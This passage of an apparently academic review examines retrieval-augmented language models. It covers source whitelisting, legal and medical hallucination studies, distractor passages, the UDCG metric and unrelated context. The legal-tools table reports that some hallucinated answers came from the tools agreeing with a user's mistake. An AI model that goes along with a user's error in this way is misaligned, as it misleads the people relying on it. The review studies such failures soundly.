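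The difference probably comes from the search, because in a shared index a useful passage has to outrank passages from every other source. PubMed makes up a large part of the medical pool, and the retrievers found its abstracts easily, but the patents are a tiny part of the chemistry pool. With BM25, the score on Mol-Instructions was 56.2 when the system searched only the patents and 35.0 when it searched everything, even though the full pool included the same patents. Pooling is a reasonable default when the needed documents rank well among the rest. Zhong and colleagues' results support searching a small collection separately when it holds most of the answers to a recognisable kind of question.

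The best source for a single question is one that contains the answer in a form the retriever can find. PubMed is such a source for the question about antiplatelet drugs, because it includes the abstract of the Cochrane review. It also includes many older and smaller studies of the same drugs.

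## How authoritative the sources are

For the question about antiplatelet drugs, PubMed may return a Cochrane review and a small trial of a single drug that match the wording equally well but differ in authority. A document's authority depends on who publishes it and who checks it before publication. Authority is separate from subject match, since a national guideline on epilepsy is highly authoritative but doesn't help answer a question about leg pain. It is also separate from accuracy, because a guideline can go out of date and an anonymous forum post can give the right risk ratio.

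Some developers let a system search only publishers with high standards, a restriction called whitelisting. The argument for whitelisting assumes that these publishers' documents contain fewer errors than other pages, and that the model follows what it reads, so better passages produce better answers. Nourbakhsh and colleagues found a small gap between expert and lay medical sources, which suggests that this doesn't always happen. The permitted documents must also contain the answers people need. Missing answers are probably why GPT-3.5 did worse on BioASQ with passages from StatPearls than with no passages.

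A restriction can also raise accuracy without making the passages any more reliable. Overall accuracy is

$$A=c\,a+(1-c)\,b$$

where *c* is the share of questions for which the retrieved passages contain the answer, *a* is the model's accuracy on those questions and *b* is its accuracy on the rest. Fewer errors in the documents raise *a*. But a smaller set of documents also changes *c*, which falls if needed documents disappear and rises if other pages used to outrank them. Suppose that *a* is 90% and *b* is 50%. If *c* rises from 60% to 80%, accuracy rises from 74% to 82%, although the passages contain as many errors as before.

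### Neurology questions with open and restricted search

The best-known test of whitelisting in medicine grew out of *Evaluating base and retrieval augmented LLMs with document or online support* (Masanneck, Meuth and Pawlitzki, 2025). That study used 130 questions written from 13 recent guidelines of the American Academy of Neurology (AAN). Half ask for knowledge and half describe a hypothetical patient. GPT-4o answered 60% correctly without retrieved passages and 87% when it could search those guidelines. A Llama model with open web search answered 67% correctly. The three neurologists who ran the study suggested that web search might do better if it covered only authoritative sites.

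*Evaluating Web Retrieval–Assisted Large Language Models With and Without Whitelisting* (Masanneck, Epping and colleagues, 2025) compared open web search with search limited to aan.com and neurology.org, the sites of the American Academy of Neurology and its journals. The study used three models from Perplexity, a company that combines web search with language models. Sonar and Sonar-Pro ran on Llama 3.3 70B, and Sonar-Reasoning-Pro ran on DeepSeek-R1. In March 2025, each model answered every question four times with open search, then four times with limited search. For comparison, the researchers put the same questions to OpenEvidence, a tool for health professionals that searches biomedical literature.

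Two neurologists rated all 3,640 answers as wrong (0), inaccurate (1) or correct (2) without knowing which system had produced them. A third settled disagreements.

| Model | Correct, open web | Correct, two sites only | Rise in mean rating (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonar | 60% | 78% | 0.23 (0.12 to 0.34) |
| Sonar-Pro | 80% | 88% | 0.08 (0.01 to 0.16) |
| Sonar-Reasoning-Pro | 81% | 89% | 0.08 (0.02 to 0.13) |

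OpenEvidence reached 82%. With open web search, 12% of Sonar's answers were wrong, and the restriction cut that share by about a third. In the two stronger models, the restriction hardly changed the share of wrong answers and mostly turned answers rated inaccurate into correct ones. Masanneck and colleagues also report that the restriction halved the variability between repeated answers, but the figures in their text compare different models. Ratings varied on 32.5% of questions for Sonar with open search and on 13.3% for the stronger Sonar-Pro with the restriction.

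The ratings of Sonar's answers varied with the sources they cited. When Sonar cited at least one nonprofessional source, such as a blog, a news site or a general health portal, the odds of a higher rating were half as large (odds ratio 0.50, 95% interval 0.37 to 0.66). When it cited an AAN or neurology journal page, they were about twice as large (2.18, 1.64 to 2.89). Halving odds of 4 to 1, for example, lowers the probability from 80% to 67%. For Sonar-Pro, only citing an AAN or neurology journal page made a significant difference (odds ratio 6.85). Sonar-Reasoning-Pro's ratings did not depend significantly on either kind of source.

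These are associations, because nobody assigned the citations at random. Questions for which the search finds no guideline page may just be harder. The result for Sonar-Reasoning-Pro is also hard to reconcile with its eight-point gain from the restriction. Either the analysis was too weak to detect the dependence, or the restriction helped in some way that citation type doesn't measure.

### Better sources or an easier search

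The questions came from guidelines on the two permitted sites, so restricting retrieval to those sites removed nearly all the pages that competed with the ones containing the answers. This raised both the authority of the sources and their coverage of the questions, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects. The scoring also favoured these sites, because answers were judged against the AAN's recommendations. A model that followed a European guideline with a different recommendation would have lost points, even if the guideline's publisher was eminent.

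Masanneck and colleagues acknowledge the coupling but think that authority was the main cause. They note that they paraphrased some of the material, that no system came close to 100%, and that OpenEvidence did about as well with a much broader index. Paraphrasing makes a page harder to match, but the page still contains the answer. The OpenEvidence result, if anything, weakens their case, because its score of 82% is about the same as the two stronger Perplexity models' scores on the open web and six or seven points below their scores on the two sites. OpenEvidence does not disclose its model, so the comparison is loose, but nothing in it suggests that authoritative literature in general produced the gain.

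They propose asking the same questions with European neurology guidelines as the only source. This would remove the documents the questions came from while still using an authoritative source. But the European guidelines will lack some answers and disagree with others, so a lower score would be hard to interpret.

A cleaner experiment would vary authority and coverage independently. For each question, researchers would prepare four sets of passages of equal length, two from a professional society and two from a general health portal. One set from each publisher would address the question and the other wouldn't. Comparing the society and portal passages that address the question would show the effect of authority, while comparing the two sets from the same publisher would show the effect of coverage. The passages would have to come from real pages, with any mistakes left in, because authoritative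 sources are supposed to be better mainly in having fewer errors. The questions should come from practising doctors rather than from either publisher.

### Highly cited and little-cited papers

A small study of burn care controlled for coverage better. In *From Data to Decisions*, Genovese, Prabha and colleagues (2025) paired 30 highly cited papers (303 citations on average) with 30 little-cited ones (21 on average) on comparable topics. They checked that both sets held enough information to answer 30 clinical questions. Gemini 1.0 Pro, an early Google model, then answered the questions from each set, and two blinded reviewers scored the answers from 1 to 5. The average score was 4.6 with the highly cited papers and 4.2 with the others, with standard deviations of 0.7 and 1.4. The difference was not significant (*p* = 0.49), and the researchers describe the two sets as equivalent.

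A test this small cannot show that the little-cited and highly cited papers work equally well. With 30 questions per set and these standard deviations, the 95% interval for the difference runs from roughly −0.2 to 1.0. The data are compatible with a slight advantage for the little-cited papers and with a full-point advantage for the highly cited ones, on a scale four points wide. If the true difference were 0.4, a study of this size would have about a 30% chance of detecting it, and raising that to 80% would take about 120 questions per set. To show equality, researchers have to state beforehand how large a difference they would ignore, and then find that the whole interval lies within that margin.

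Most of the observed gap comes from three responses in which Gemini, using the little-cited papers, failed to answer the question although the information was in the text. Each of these responses scored 1. Without them, the average for the little-cited papers would have been about the same as for the highly cited ones. The failures look like a problem with finding or using a passage rather than a flaw in the papers.

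The scoring would have missed errors in the papers because the reviewers compared each answer with the source text. An answer that faithfully repeated a paper's mistake could have scored 5. Citation counts are a rough measure of authority, since they reflect how much attention a paper receives. Because all 60 papers came from peer-reviewed sources, the study provides little evidence about the difference between retrieving a guideline and retrieving a blog.

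### Legal research tools

In law, a source's authority depends on the question as well as the publisher. A court must follow some decisions and may disregard others, depending on the jurisdiction, the date and whether a higher court has overruled them. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) therefore proposes judging the relation between each claim and its source, because even a real and respected source may not support the claim.

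Legal research tools hallucinate even though they search vetted collections, which suggests that whitelisting sources isn't enough to prevent errors. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested three of these tools on 202 questions in spring 2024 and scored the answers by hand. They counted a response as hallucinated if it made a false statement or cited a source that didn't support its claim. Lexis+ AI was accurate on 65% of questions and hallucinated on about 17%. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research was accurate on about 42% and hallucinated on 33%. Ask Practical Law AI was accurate on about 20%, hallucinated on about 17%, and gave no answer or no citations on the rest.

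All three legal research tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4 without retrieval. But the Westlaw and Practical Law tools also answered fewer questions, and the answers they did give were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's.

Magesh and colleagues compared the hallucinated responses with the documents that each tool had retrieved. The table shows the share of these responses that each cause contributed to, and a hallucination can have more than one cause.

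| Cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Practical Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor retrieval | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| Authority that does not apply | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| Reasoning error | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| Agreement with a user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

A judicial opinion can be accurate throughout and still contain many statements that are not law, such as the parties' arguments and the rulings it rejects. Choosing a reliable publisher doesn't help a model distinguish these statements from the law. Lexis+ AI, for instance, presented the rule from a California case, *Arturo D.*, as valid law and cited *People v. Lopez*, which had overturned it. The Westlaw tool wrote that the Supreme Court had decided in *Robers v. U.S.* that collateral counts as returned loan money, but the court had held the opposite. In another answer, the Westlaw tool attributed a company's announcement to the court that was describing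 it.

A narrow collection can also leave responses incomplete. Practical Law contains more than 90,000 resources that the company's lawyers wrote or curated, but no general body of cases and statutes. Magesh and colleagues found that 62% of responses were incomplete, which they attribute to this limited collection.

These products have changed since 2024. Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) used 200 questions from American law firms. Three legal tools (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) averaged 80% for accuracy, the same as ChatGPT with ordinary web search, but scored six points higher than ChatGPT for citing relevant and valid sources. ChatGPT's citations were better only on questions that needed the most recent law, probably because legal tools often search only their own databases. Vetted collections therefore seem to have improved the citations more than the answers, although the tools also differ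 in many other ways. The market leaders did not take part, according to Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out*.

Retrieval-augmented systems can make errors even when they search official legal text. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) analysed eight systems that searched either the European Union's data protection regulation or a national civil code. Between 8% and 48% of answers contained at least one claim that the evidence contradicted or did not support. Changing only the retriever, from BM25 to a vector method, raised GPT-5's rate of such answers on the data protection regulation from 20% to 36%.

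The exact rates may be unreliable. A second count covers only claims that contradict the evidence, so it should never be higher than the first. But for GPT-5 with BM25 on the civil code, the first count is 8.3% of answers and the second is 16.6%. The two counts may use different reference texts, or the table may contain a mistake.

Some of these errors reach the courts. The legal research blog beSpacific (2026) reports in *"Hallucinations" by West and Lexis AI?* that in April 2026 a federal appeals court found errors in a brief prepared with Westlaw's CoCounsel. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) describes a case from October 2026 in which someone who wrote court filings admitted taking propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them. Such cases show that the problem did not end with the tools of 2024, but they can't be used to calculate an error rate.

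### Whether models weigh a source's credibility

Restricting the search would matter less if models gave weak sources less weight on their own. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested this with 13 open models from the Qwen2.5, OLMo-2, Llama-3 and Gemma-3 families. Each model read two tables that disagreed about one fact, such as the birth date of an invented person, so parametric knowledge was no help. The measure is how much the probability of answer A changes when the tables carry the names of their sources:

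$$SP=P(A\mid\text{sources named})-P(A\mid\text{no sources})$$

When they weren't told to consider credibility, 11 of the 13 models favoured governments and newspapers over private individuals and social media users. But when the table from a social media user appeared twice, the probabilities shifted by 30 points on average, and every model favoured it over the government's table. Naming two users above a single table shifted them by only six points, so repeating the text had far more effect than adding a source. Prompting the models to assess credibility and ignore repetition helped, but usually didn't restore the original order. Websites often copy one another, so an open search can easily return the same weak claim several times.

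A scientific style can also give a source more influence than it deserves. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, had six models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, estimate a figure from four sources that disagreed. One source described a plausible method and sometimes added statistics, which were either valid or impossible. In one scenario it reported a 95% interval 0.06 percentage points wide from a sample of 2,400, which would normally give an interval about four points wide. When the other three sources all contradicted this one, impossible statistics added about 74% as much influence as valid ones.

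When the models reviewed the claim with the impossible interval by itself, they identified the flaw at least 95% of the time. But with all four sources in the prompt, Opus 4.5 questioned the interval in only 15% of its reasoning traces, and in most of those it still endorsed the source.

Pradhan and Goley also tried a checklist that named the exact statistical checks, and concluded that it produced only blanket scepticism. But GPT-5.4 appears to have become more sceptical mainly of impossible statistics. On a scale from 0 (following the other sources) to 1 (following the dissenting one), the checklist lowered the model's score from 0.48 to 0.26 for impossible statistics and only from 0.58 to 0.54 for valid ones. Writing such a checklist, however, requires knowing in advance what is wrong with the documents.

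Results for the newest models vary widely. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, gave 13 models two conflicting reports, along with a record of how often each source had been right. They swapped the two records and measured how much more often a model chose a report when its source had the better record. They also asked the models, in a separate prompt, which source was more reliable.

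| Model | Identified the better source | Effect of the swap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 |

All six models could identify the source with the better record, but the record didn't affect Qwen3.8-27B's choices, while GPT-6 Sol followed the better source every time. GPT-5.4 responded far more to whether reports rested on independent evidence, which changed its choices by 70 points. Instructions can also help. When Zhang and colleagues gave two other 27-billion-parameter Qwen models a structured summary of the evidence, adding a rule for weighing it raised the effect of the swap by 39 points in one model and 47 in the other.

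These prompts stated each source's past reliability. A retrieved web page may show its publisher and date, but it rarely includes a record of the publisher's past accuracy, so the model has to judge the source by other signs. In a small experiment for *ConflictScore* (2026), the open model gpt-oss-20b assessed the trustworthiness of retrieved documents before revising its answers to TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Its score rose from 85.03 to 85.19.

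## Whether each passage is relevant

A trustworthy source helps only if the passage retrieved from it bears on the question. Relevance concerns one passage and one question, while sufficient context depends on all the retrieved passages together. Five passages can each be relevant and still all omit the same fact that the answer requires.

Researchers use "relevant" in three senses. A passage can be on the subject of the question, it can contain the answer, or it can be useful, meaning that it makes a particular model more likely to answer correctly. Accuracy depends on whether the passages are useful, but retrievers estimate whether a passage is on the subject, and most test sets label passages by whether they contain the answer.

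### Passages that are relevant in only one sense

The table below shows how the three senses differ for the question of whether antiplatelet drugs lower mortality in people with claudication. The last column is a guess at what a typical model would do.

| Passage | On the subject | Contains the answer | Use to a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sentence stating that the drugs lower mortality | Yes | Yes | High |
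| A table row with "0.76 (0.60 to 0.98)" and no comment | Yes | Yes | Depends on whether the model can interpret a risk ratio |
| A paragraph on indigestion as a side effect | Yes | No | None, and it may prompt a wrong guess |
| A trial of aspirin after heart attacks | Partly | No | May tip the model towards the right answer |
| A paragraph on dental fillings | No | No | None |

The problem with the table row is realistic. Wang and Chen had GPT-4o write questions and answers from Cochrane abstracts. Their human reviewers noticed that GPT-4o sometimes missed a significant result that an abstract reported with a confidence interval excluding 1 but no *p*-value.

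Studies also differ in how they decide whether a passage contains the answer. *The Distracting Effect* (Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues, 2025) counted a passage as relevant if it included the reference answer word for word or if a second model judged that the passage implied it. Matching words works for a birth date but not for a yes-or-no question, because a passage can contain the word "yes" without answering the question. *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG* (Yeh and Li, 2026) used GPT-5 to label the documents and also counted those with only part of the supporting information as relevant. A document that counts as relevant in one study could therefore count as a distractor in another.

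### How strongly a passage distracts

Distractors are not all equally harmful. Amiraz and colleagues measure the harm by showing a model one question and one irrelevant passage, with the instruction to answer from the passage or to write "NO-RESPONSE" if the passage doesn't contain the answer. The distracting effect of passage *p* for question *q* is the probability that the model fails to abstain:

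$$DE_q(p)=1-P(\text{NO-RESPONSE}\mid q,p)$$

If a model given the paragraph on indigestion has a 30% probability of abstaining, the paragraph's distracting effect is 0.7. The calculation takes little compute because the model only has to process the prompt, not generate an answer.

Amiraz and colleagues applied this to seven open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, using general-knowledge questions and passages from Wikipedia. Irrelevant passages near the top of the ranking distracted the models more than those further down. Adding a reranking step made the irrelevant passages in the top five even more distracting. Their explanation is that an irrelevant passage ranks highly because it resembles an answer, and this resemblance also misleads the language model. A better retriever returns fewer irrelevant passages, but those it does return are therefore more harmful. The scores correlated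 strongly between models, so a passage that distracts one model is likely to distract others.

They also had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write distractors of four kinds:

- **Related topic:** for the question of when Abraham Lincoln was born, a passage with the birth date of his son Robert.
- **Hypothetical:** a passage in which the answer would be different, such as the custom for a fifth wedding anniversary in ancient Rome.
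- **Negation:** a wrong answer that the passage itself rejects, for example as a common misconception.
- **Modal statement:** a wrong answer that the passage presents as merely possible.

Medical abstracts contain many sentences of the last two kinds, because authors report hypotheses and then reject them.

Researchers also found distractors by changing the search. They subtracted the vector of the correct answer from the vector of the question, so that the retriever returned passages close to the question but far from the answer. For a noticeable share of questions, the combined methods found a much more distracting passage than ordinary retrieval did. Models trained on these harder examples answered up to 7.5% more accurately than models trained on ordinary retrieved passages, so training can make models less vulnerable to distractors.

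The measure is flawed because it also counts correct answers from parametric knowledge. A model trained on Lincoln's birth date may give it despite the instruction, which raises the distracting effect even though the passage did not mislead the model. Amiraz and colleagues respond that they only compare passages for the same question, where this tendency should be about equal. That is reasonable, but a score of 0.8 still does not mean an 80% chance of a wrong answer.

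A more practical test includes the answer in the prompt alongside the distractors. In *Redefining Retrieval Evaluation in the Era of LLMs*, Trappolini, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025) gave six models one relevant passage and four irrelevant ones, which were either weak distractors (distracting effect below 0.2) or strong ones (above 0.8). Llama-3.3-70B answered 90.3% of questions correctly with the weak distractors and 83.5% with the strong ones. Qwen2.5-7B dropped from 87.8% to 78.7%, and the other four models lost five to seven percentage points. Strong distractors therefore raised the error rate considerably, but the models still answered about four in five questions correctly.

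### Scoring passages by their use to the model

Traditional measures of search quality give those two prompts the same score. The most common one, nDCG (normalised discounted cumulative gain), adds points for each relevant passage, with fewer points for lower-ranked passages and none for irrelevant ones. This suits people, who read from the top and skip what they don't need, but a language model processes the whole prompt.

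Trappolini and colleagues replace the label "relevant" with a usefulness score:

$$u(q,p)=R(q,p)\,\bigl(1-P(\text{NO-RESPONSE}\mid q,p)\bigr)$$

*R* is 1 if the passage contains the answer and −1 if it doesn't. A passage that contains the answer in a form the model can use scores near 1, and one whose answer the model can't extract scores near 0. A strong distractor scores near −1. Their measure for a set of *k* passages, UDCG (utility and distraction-aware cumulative gain), combines *S*₊, the sum of the positive scores, with *S*₋, the sum of the negative ones:

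$$\text{UDCG}=\sigma\!\left(\frac{S_{+}+\gamma\,S_{-}}{k}\right)$$

The function *σ*(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*x*</sup>) maps the sum to a value between 0 and 1, and *γ*, set at 1/3, gives distraction less weight than usefulness. For five passages, one with a usefulness of 0.9 and four distractors, UDCG is 0.54 if the distractors score −0.1 each and 0.49 if they score −0.9 each. With *γ* at 1/3, the score always lies between 0.42 and 0.73, so it is useful only for ranking and can't be read as the probability of a correct answer.

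To test UDCG, Trappolini and colleagues drew ten sets of five passages for each question and had a model answer from each set. They ranked the sets by outcome, with correct answers first, then abstentions, then wrong answers. Spearman's correlation compares this ranking with the one that a measure predicts, and is 1 when the two agree fully and 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation averages 0.64 for UDCG and 0.54 for nDCG across six models and five question sets. Trappolini and colleagues describe the improvement as ten points, which matches these averages, but also as 36%, although the relative gain between the averages is 18%.

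About a third of UDCG's advantage over nDCG comes from ignoring rank. Precision, which also ignores rank and is just the share of retrieved passages that are relevant, reaches an average correlation of 0.58. Removing the distraction term from UDCG lowered its correlation by only about 4% on one question set. Counting relevant passages therefore gives a decent estimate of how well a model will answer, and measuring distraction refines that estimate.

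The benefit is clearer in the share of wrong answers. For each question, the best five of 25 retrieved passages were chosen once by relevance label and once by usefulness score. Both methods ranked every relevant passage above the irrelevant ones, so they differed mainly in which irrelevant passages filled the remaining places. Choosing by usefulness raised the share of correct answers by less than two points for every model. Llama-3.3-70B's share of wrong answers fell from 9.5% to 3.0%, mainly because it abstained more often, and the other models' shares fell by 40% or more.

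The scoring favours this result somewhat. It counted an answer as correct only if the prompt contained a relevant passage, so a true answer from parametric knowledge counted as wrong. This suits a hospital system that must base every answer on its documents, but it overstates the errors that a reader would notice. UDCG is also suited to evaluating a retriever rather than choosing passages in live use, because calculating *R* requires already knowing the answer.

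### The source abstract, a PubMed search or a random abstract

Wang and Chen tested two OpenAI models on medical questions, varying the relevance of the text supplied with each question. They gave the models either the Cochrane abstract the question came from, the top three abstracts from a PubMed search that excluded this source, or a random abstract on another subject. The models had to answer "yes", "no" or "no evidence".

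| Abstracts in the prompt | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.3% | 67.8% |
| The source abstract | 91.6% | 93.2% |
| Top three from PubMed | 79.9% | 75.2% |
| One random abstract | 58.1% | 65.1% |

GPT-4o-mini's results fall in the expected order, and the gaps are large, but its loss from a random abstract is within the margin of error of about four points. Its baseline accuracy of 60.3% without passages is no better than that of a program that always answers "yes", since "yes" is the correct answer to 60.6% of the questions in the full set.

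The scores with the source abstract partly measure agreement with GPT-4o, which wrote the reference answers from the same abstracts. Human reviewers accepted 85% of the question-and-answer pairs they checked. A model that interpreted an abstract more accurately than GPT-4o would sometimes lose points. The gain of almost 20 points with PubMed is more interesting because it depends less on this agreement. It shows that other papers on the subject can often supply the answer. Some of them may be earlier or later versions of the same Cochrane review, since PubMed lists updates as separate records.

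The GPT-5 column is much less reliable. Wang and Chen tested GPT-5 with passages only on 500 questions it had answered wrongly without them, then extrapolated the results. Passages can't lower accuracy on questions the model already got wrong, so those questions alone can't explain the drop from 67.8% to 65.1% with a random abstract, and Wang and Chen don't explain the calculation. These figures are too unreliable to show that GPT-5 gains less from a PubMed search than the smaller model does.

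### When the prompt is known to contain the answer

Two studies of PubMedQA's yes/no/maybe questions tried to remove the uncertainty of retrieval and got very different results. In *The economics of accuracy for medical reasoning with large language models*, Bhattacharyya and Kamabattula (2026) gave the source abstract for each of 1,000 questions to Google's Gemma models and to the MedGemma versions, which are trained further on medical data. Nourbakhsh and colleagues let their four retrievers search PubMed and kept 100 questions for which a language model judged that every retriever had found enough information. They then repeated the test with 20 unrelated documents mixed in.

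The table gives accuracy in percent. The Gemma results are for answers without written reasoning, and the others are for passages that BM25 retrieved.

| Model | No passages | Answer in the prompt | With 20 unrelated documents added |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 27B | 43.3 | 74.7 | |
| Gemma-3 27B | 21.2 | 60.0 | |
| MedGemma 4B | 33.4 | 73.1 | |
| Gemma-3 4B | 24.2 | 60.3 | |
| Gemma-3 1B | 40.2 | 58.5 | |
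| Llama-3.1-70B | 41 | 66 | 26 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41 | 58 | 30 |
| Mistral-7B | 46 | 51 | 31 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41 | 38 | 31 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 38 | 35 | 25 |

All five Gemma models gained at least 18 points, including one with a billion parameters, but neither Qwen model gained anything. Nourbakhsh and colleagues conclude that many models struggle to use the relevant evidence they have.

Differences between the tests could also explain the results. The source abstract always contains the answer, because the question was written from it, but a model can be wrong when it judges retrieved passages to be sufficient. Such errors may have affected accuracy, since Llama-3.1-70B scored 66% with passages from BM25 but 54% with passages from MedCPT, although the judge had approved both sets. BM25 may have returned the source abstract more often. With 100 questions, each score also has a margin of error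 of nearly ten points, so the Qwen models' small losses could be due to chance.

But neither point explains why a 72-billion-parameter model would gain nothing from passages that raised Llama-3.1-70B's score by 25 points. The difference might come from how the researchers obtained and read the answers. Bhattacharyya and Kamabattula constrained the form of the answers and had a second model compare each one with the reference answer. This second model agreed with a human on 198 of 200 responses. Nourbakhsh and colleagues presumably used the same prompt as on the examination sets, which asks for detailed responses and doesn't mention yes, no or maybe. They again don't describe how they extracted a choice from each response. If Qwen2.5-72B tended to write balanced summaries, its answers could have scored badly even if it understood the abstract well. This is a conjecture, but it fits the Gemma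 results better than the idea that such a large model can't use an abstract.

How much the right passage helps depends on how the model is prompted as well as on the model. With the source abstract, MedGemma 27B scored 77.4% when it reasoned briefly before answering, but only 70.1% when Bhattacharyya and Kamabattula made it reason for at least 1,024 tokens. The same change lowered Gemma-3 27B's score by eleven points. The researchers call this overthinking, because the models abandoned answers they had correctly taken from the abstract. Without the abstract, longer reasoning usually helped.

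### Whether unrelated text does harm

Distractors lower accuracy in every study that isolates them, but the effect of text on an entirely different subject is disputed. According to a summary by Amiraz and colleagues, Cuconasu and colleagues found in 2024 that random passages left answer quality unchanged while distractors lowered it. Wang and Chen's result for random abstracts agrees with this. But in the test by Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 20 unrelated documents lowered the models' scores by between 7 and 40 points and left all of them below their no-retrieval baseline.

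Yeh and Li provide the most direct comparison, using three open models from 2025. They gave each model a relevant document alone, with three distractors, or with three documents retrieved for another question, and they put the documents in random order. On each of four sets of general questions, they scored the questions that the model could answer without documents separately from those it couldn't. The table shows the unweighted average of these eight scores.

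| Model | Relevant document only | With three distractors | With three unrelated documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 27B | 72.0% | 62.0% | 64.9% |
| Llama 4 17B | 73.3% | 64.6% | 72.6% |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 77.3% | 67.2% | 78.1% |

Distractors lowered accuracy in all 24 comparisons behind these averages. Accuracy fell by 14 points on questions that the models couldn't answer by themselves and by about 5 on the others. Unrelated documents did less harm than distractors in 22 of the 24, and for two of the models they made almost no difference. Yeh and Li describe performance as largely preserved whenever a relevant document is present. That is a fair description of the results with unrelated text, but distractors lowered accuracy by about ten points.

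As Llama 4 processed the prompts, its internal numerical states for prompts with unrelated documents formed a separate group by the middle layers, while those for prompts with relevant documents and prompts with distractors remained mixed until much later. This suggests that unrelated text is less harmful than distractors because a model can distinguish it from useful text with less processing.

An unrelated document has a very different effect when it is the only one in the prompt. In that case, Gemma-3 27B abstained on 97.6% of the trivia questions it could answer without any document. The same model before instruction tuning (training to follow requests) still answered 89.4% of such questions correctly. The tuned model presumably treated the document as the only permitted basis for an answer. A system that does this loses correct answers whenever its knowledge base has nothing on the subject,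 although it also avoids some false ones.

### Why accuracy fell below chance

Llama-3.1-70B's fall from 66% to 26% most needs explaining. Random guessing among yes, no and maybe would be right about a third of the time, and confusion alone should not lower accuracy below that. A score of 26% on 100 questions could be chance, but the average over all five models and four retrievers is 28%, and only three of the 20 combinations exceed a third.

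One possible cause is that the researchers couldn't read a choice from many responses. Something similar seems to have happened elsewhere in the same study, when Nourbakhsh and colleagues put ten worked examples into the prompt instead of one. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on four-option questions fell from 82.9% to 10.1%. Guessing would give 25%, so many of its responses very likely lacked a usable choice. This explanation is weaker for Llama-3.1-70B, whose accuracy didn't change with the number of examples. It also did best on examination questions with 25 or more retrieved abstracts, so a long prompt alone did not make its answers unusable.

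The models may instead have hedged. Given 20 documents on other subjects, a model might answer "maybe" or write that the evidence is insufficient, and both count as errors when the reference answer is yes or no. Gemma-3 27B scored 21.2% on PubMedQA with no documents, so a model can score below chance on these questions without being distracted by documents. Unreadable answers explain little of that score, since they made up at most 2% of responses in the study by Bhattacharyya and Kamabattula. Forcing the model to reason longer raised its accuracy without documents from 24.2% to 42.1%. It had no new information, so the low scores must partly reflect how it answered rather than what it knew.

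In *URAG*, Nguyen, Dang and colleagues (2026) converted eight datasets to multiple choice and took the option to which the model gave the highest probability, so no answer could be unreadable. On DialFact, Llama-3.1-8B had to judge whether a claim from a conversation was supported, refuted or impossible to judge from the information given. When all the retrieved documents came from an unrelated healthcare collection, accuracy fell from 43% without retrieval to between 31% and 38%, depending on the retrieval method. On ODEX, a programming task, accuracy with documents from the same kind of collection stayed within a percentage point of the 87% scored without retrieval for most methods. In the version of the test that produced these figures, the prompt also showed the model its own initial confidence, and the DialFact figures are based on only 200 questions.

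Unrelated text can reduce accuracy to about the level of guessing even when the answer format has no effect. The difference between the two tasks fits hedging, because only DialFact has an option for insufficient information. Nguyen and colleagues prefer the explanation that irrelevant text does little harm when a model can already answer correctly without it. Their data fit both explanations, because the programming task lacks that option and is also easy for the model.

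They also tested adding ten randomly chosen documents to ten retrieved ones. Accuracy again held up on ODEX but fell markedly with most methods on DialFact and on a task of matching descriptions to code changes. The code task has no option for hedging either, which seems to support their explanation. However, its documents all came from a single software project, where files share names and vocabulary, so the random ones were probably closer to distractors than to unrelated text.

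The amount of unrelated text also differs greatly between the studies. Wang and Chen added one unrelated abstract, and Yeh and Li added three unrelated documents to one other document. Nourbakhsh and colleagues added 20 to what were presumably five, so about 80% of the documents were unrelated. They nevertheless describe this as a small amount of distracting context. None of the three studies increased the number of unrelated documents gradually, so their results don't show how much unrelated text can be added before it becomes a problem.

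Position is a less likely cause. When Trappolini and colleagues moved one relevant passage through a series of irrelevant ones, Qwen2.5-7B did worst with the passage in the middle. But with ordinary retrieved sets, a version of UDCG that learned a separate weight for each position predicted accuracy barely better than the version without such weights (0.643 against 0.640). Nourbakhsh and colleagues don't report where they put the unrelated documents, but position would have to matter far more than this to explain a 40-point loss.

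The strength of the model does not explain the disagreement either. GPT-4o-mini, a small model, lost almost no accuracy when given a random abstract, while Llama-3.1-70B lost more than Llama-3.1-8B when given 20 unrelated documents. The newer models that Yeh and Li tested were mostly robust, but they were also given far less irrelevant text.

Distractors are the main danger for a system that retrieves only a few passages. The drop to 26% is weak evidence that unrelated text destroys a model's ability to find an answer, because hedging or misread responses could produce the same figure. Counting the yes, no, maybe and unreadable responses with 0, 5, 10 and 20 unrelated documents in the prompt would show which of these happened.

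## Whether the passages together cover the answer

Many questions need several facts for a full answer, which may be spread over several documents. Coverage is the share of these facts that a set of documents contains. A highly relevant document adds nothing to coverage if others in the set already contain the same facts.

A needed fact can get lost at three points. The knowledge base may not contain it, the retriever may fail to return it, or the model may leave it out of the answer despite having it in the prompt. The probability that the documents contribute the fact to the answer is therefore a product:

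$$P(\text{contributed})=P(\text{in knowledge base})\cdot P(\text{retrieved}\mid\text{in knowledge base})\cdot P(\text{used}\mid\text{retrieved})$$

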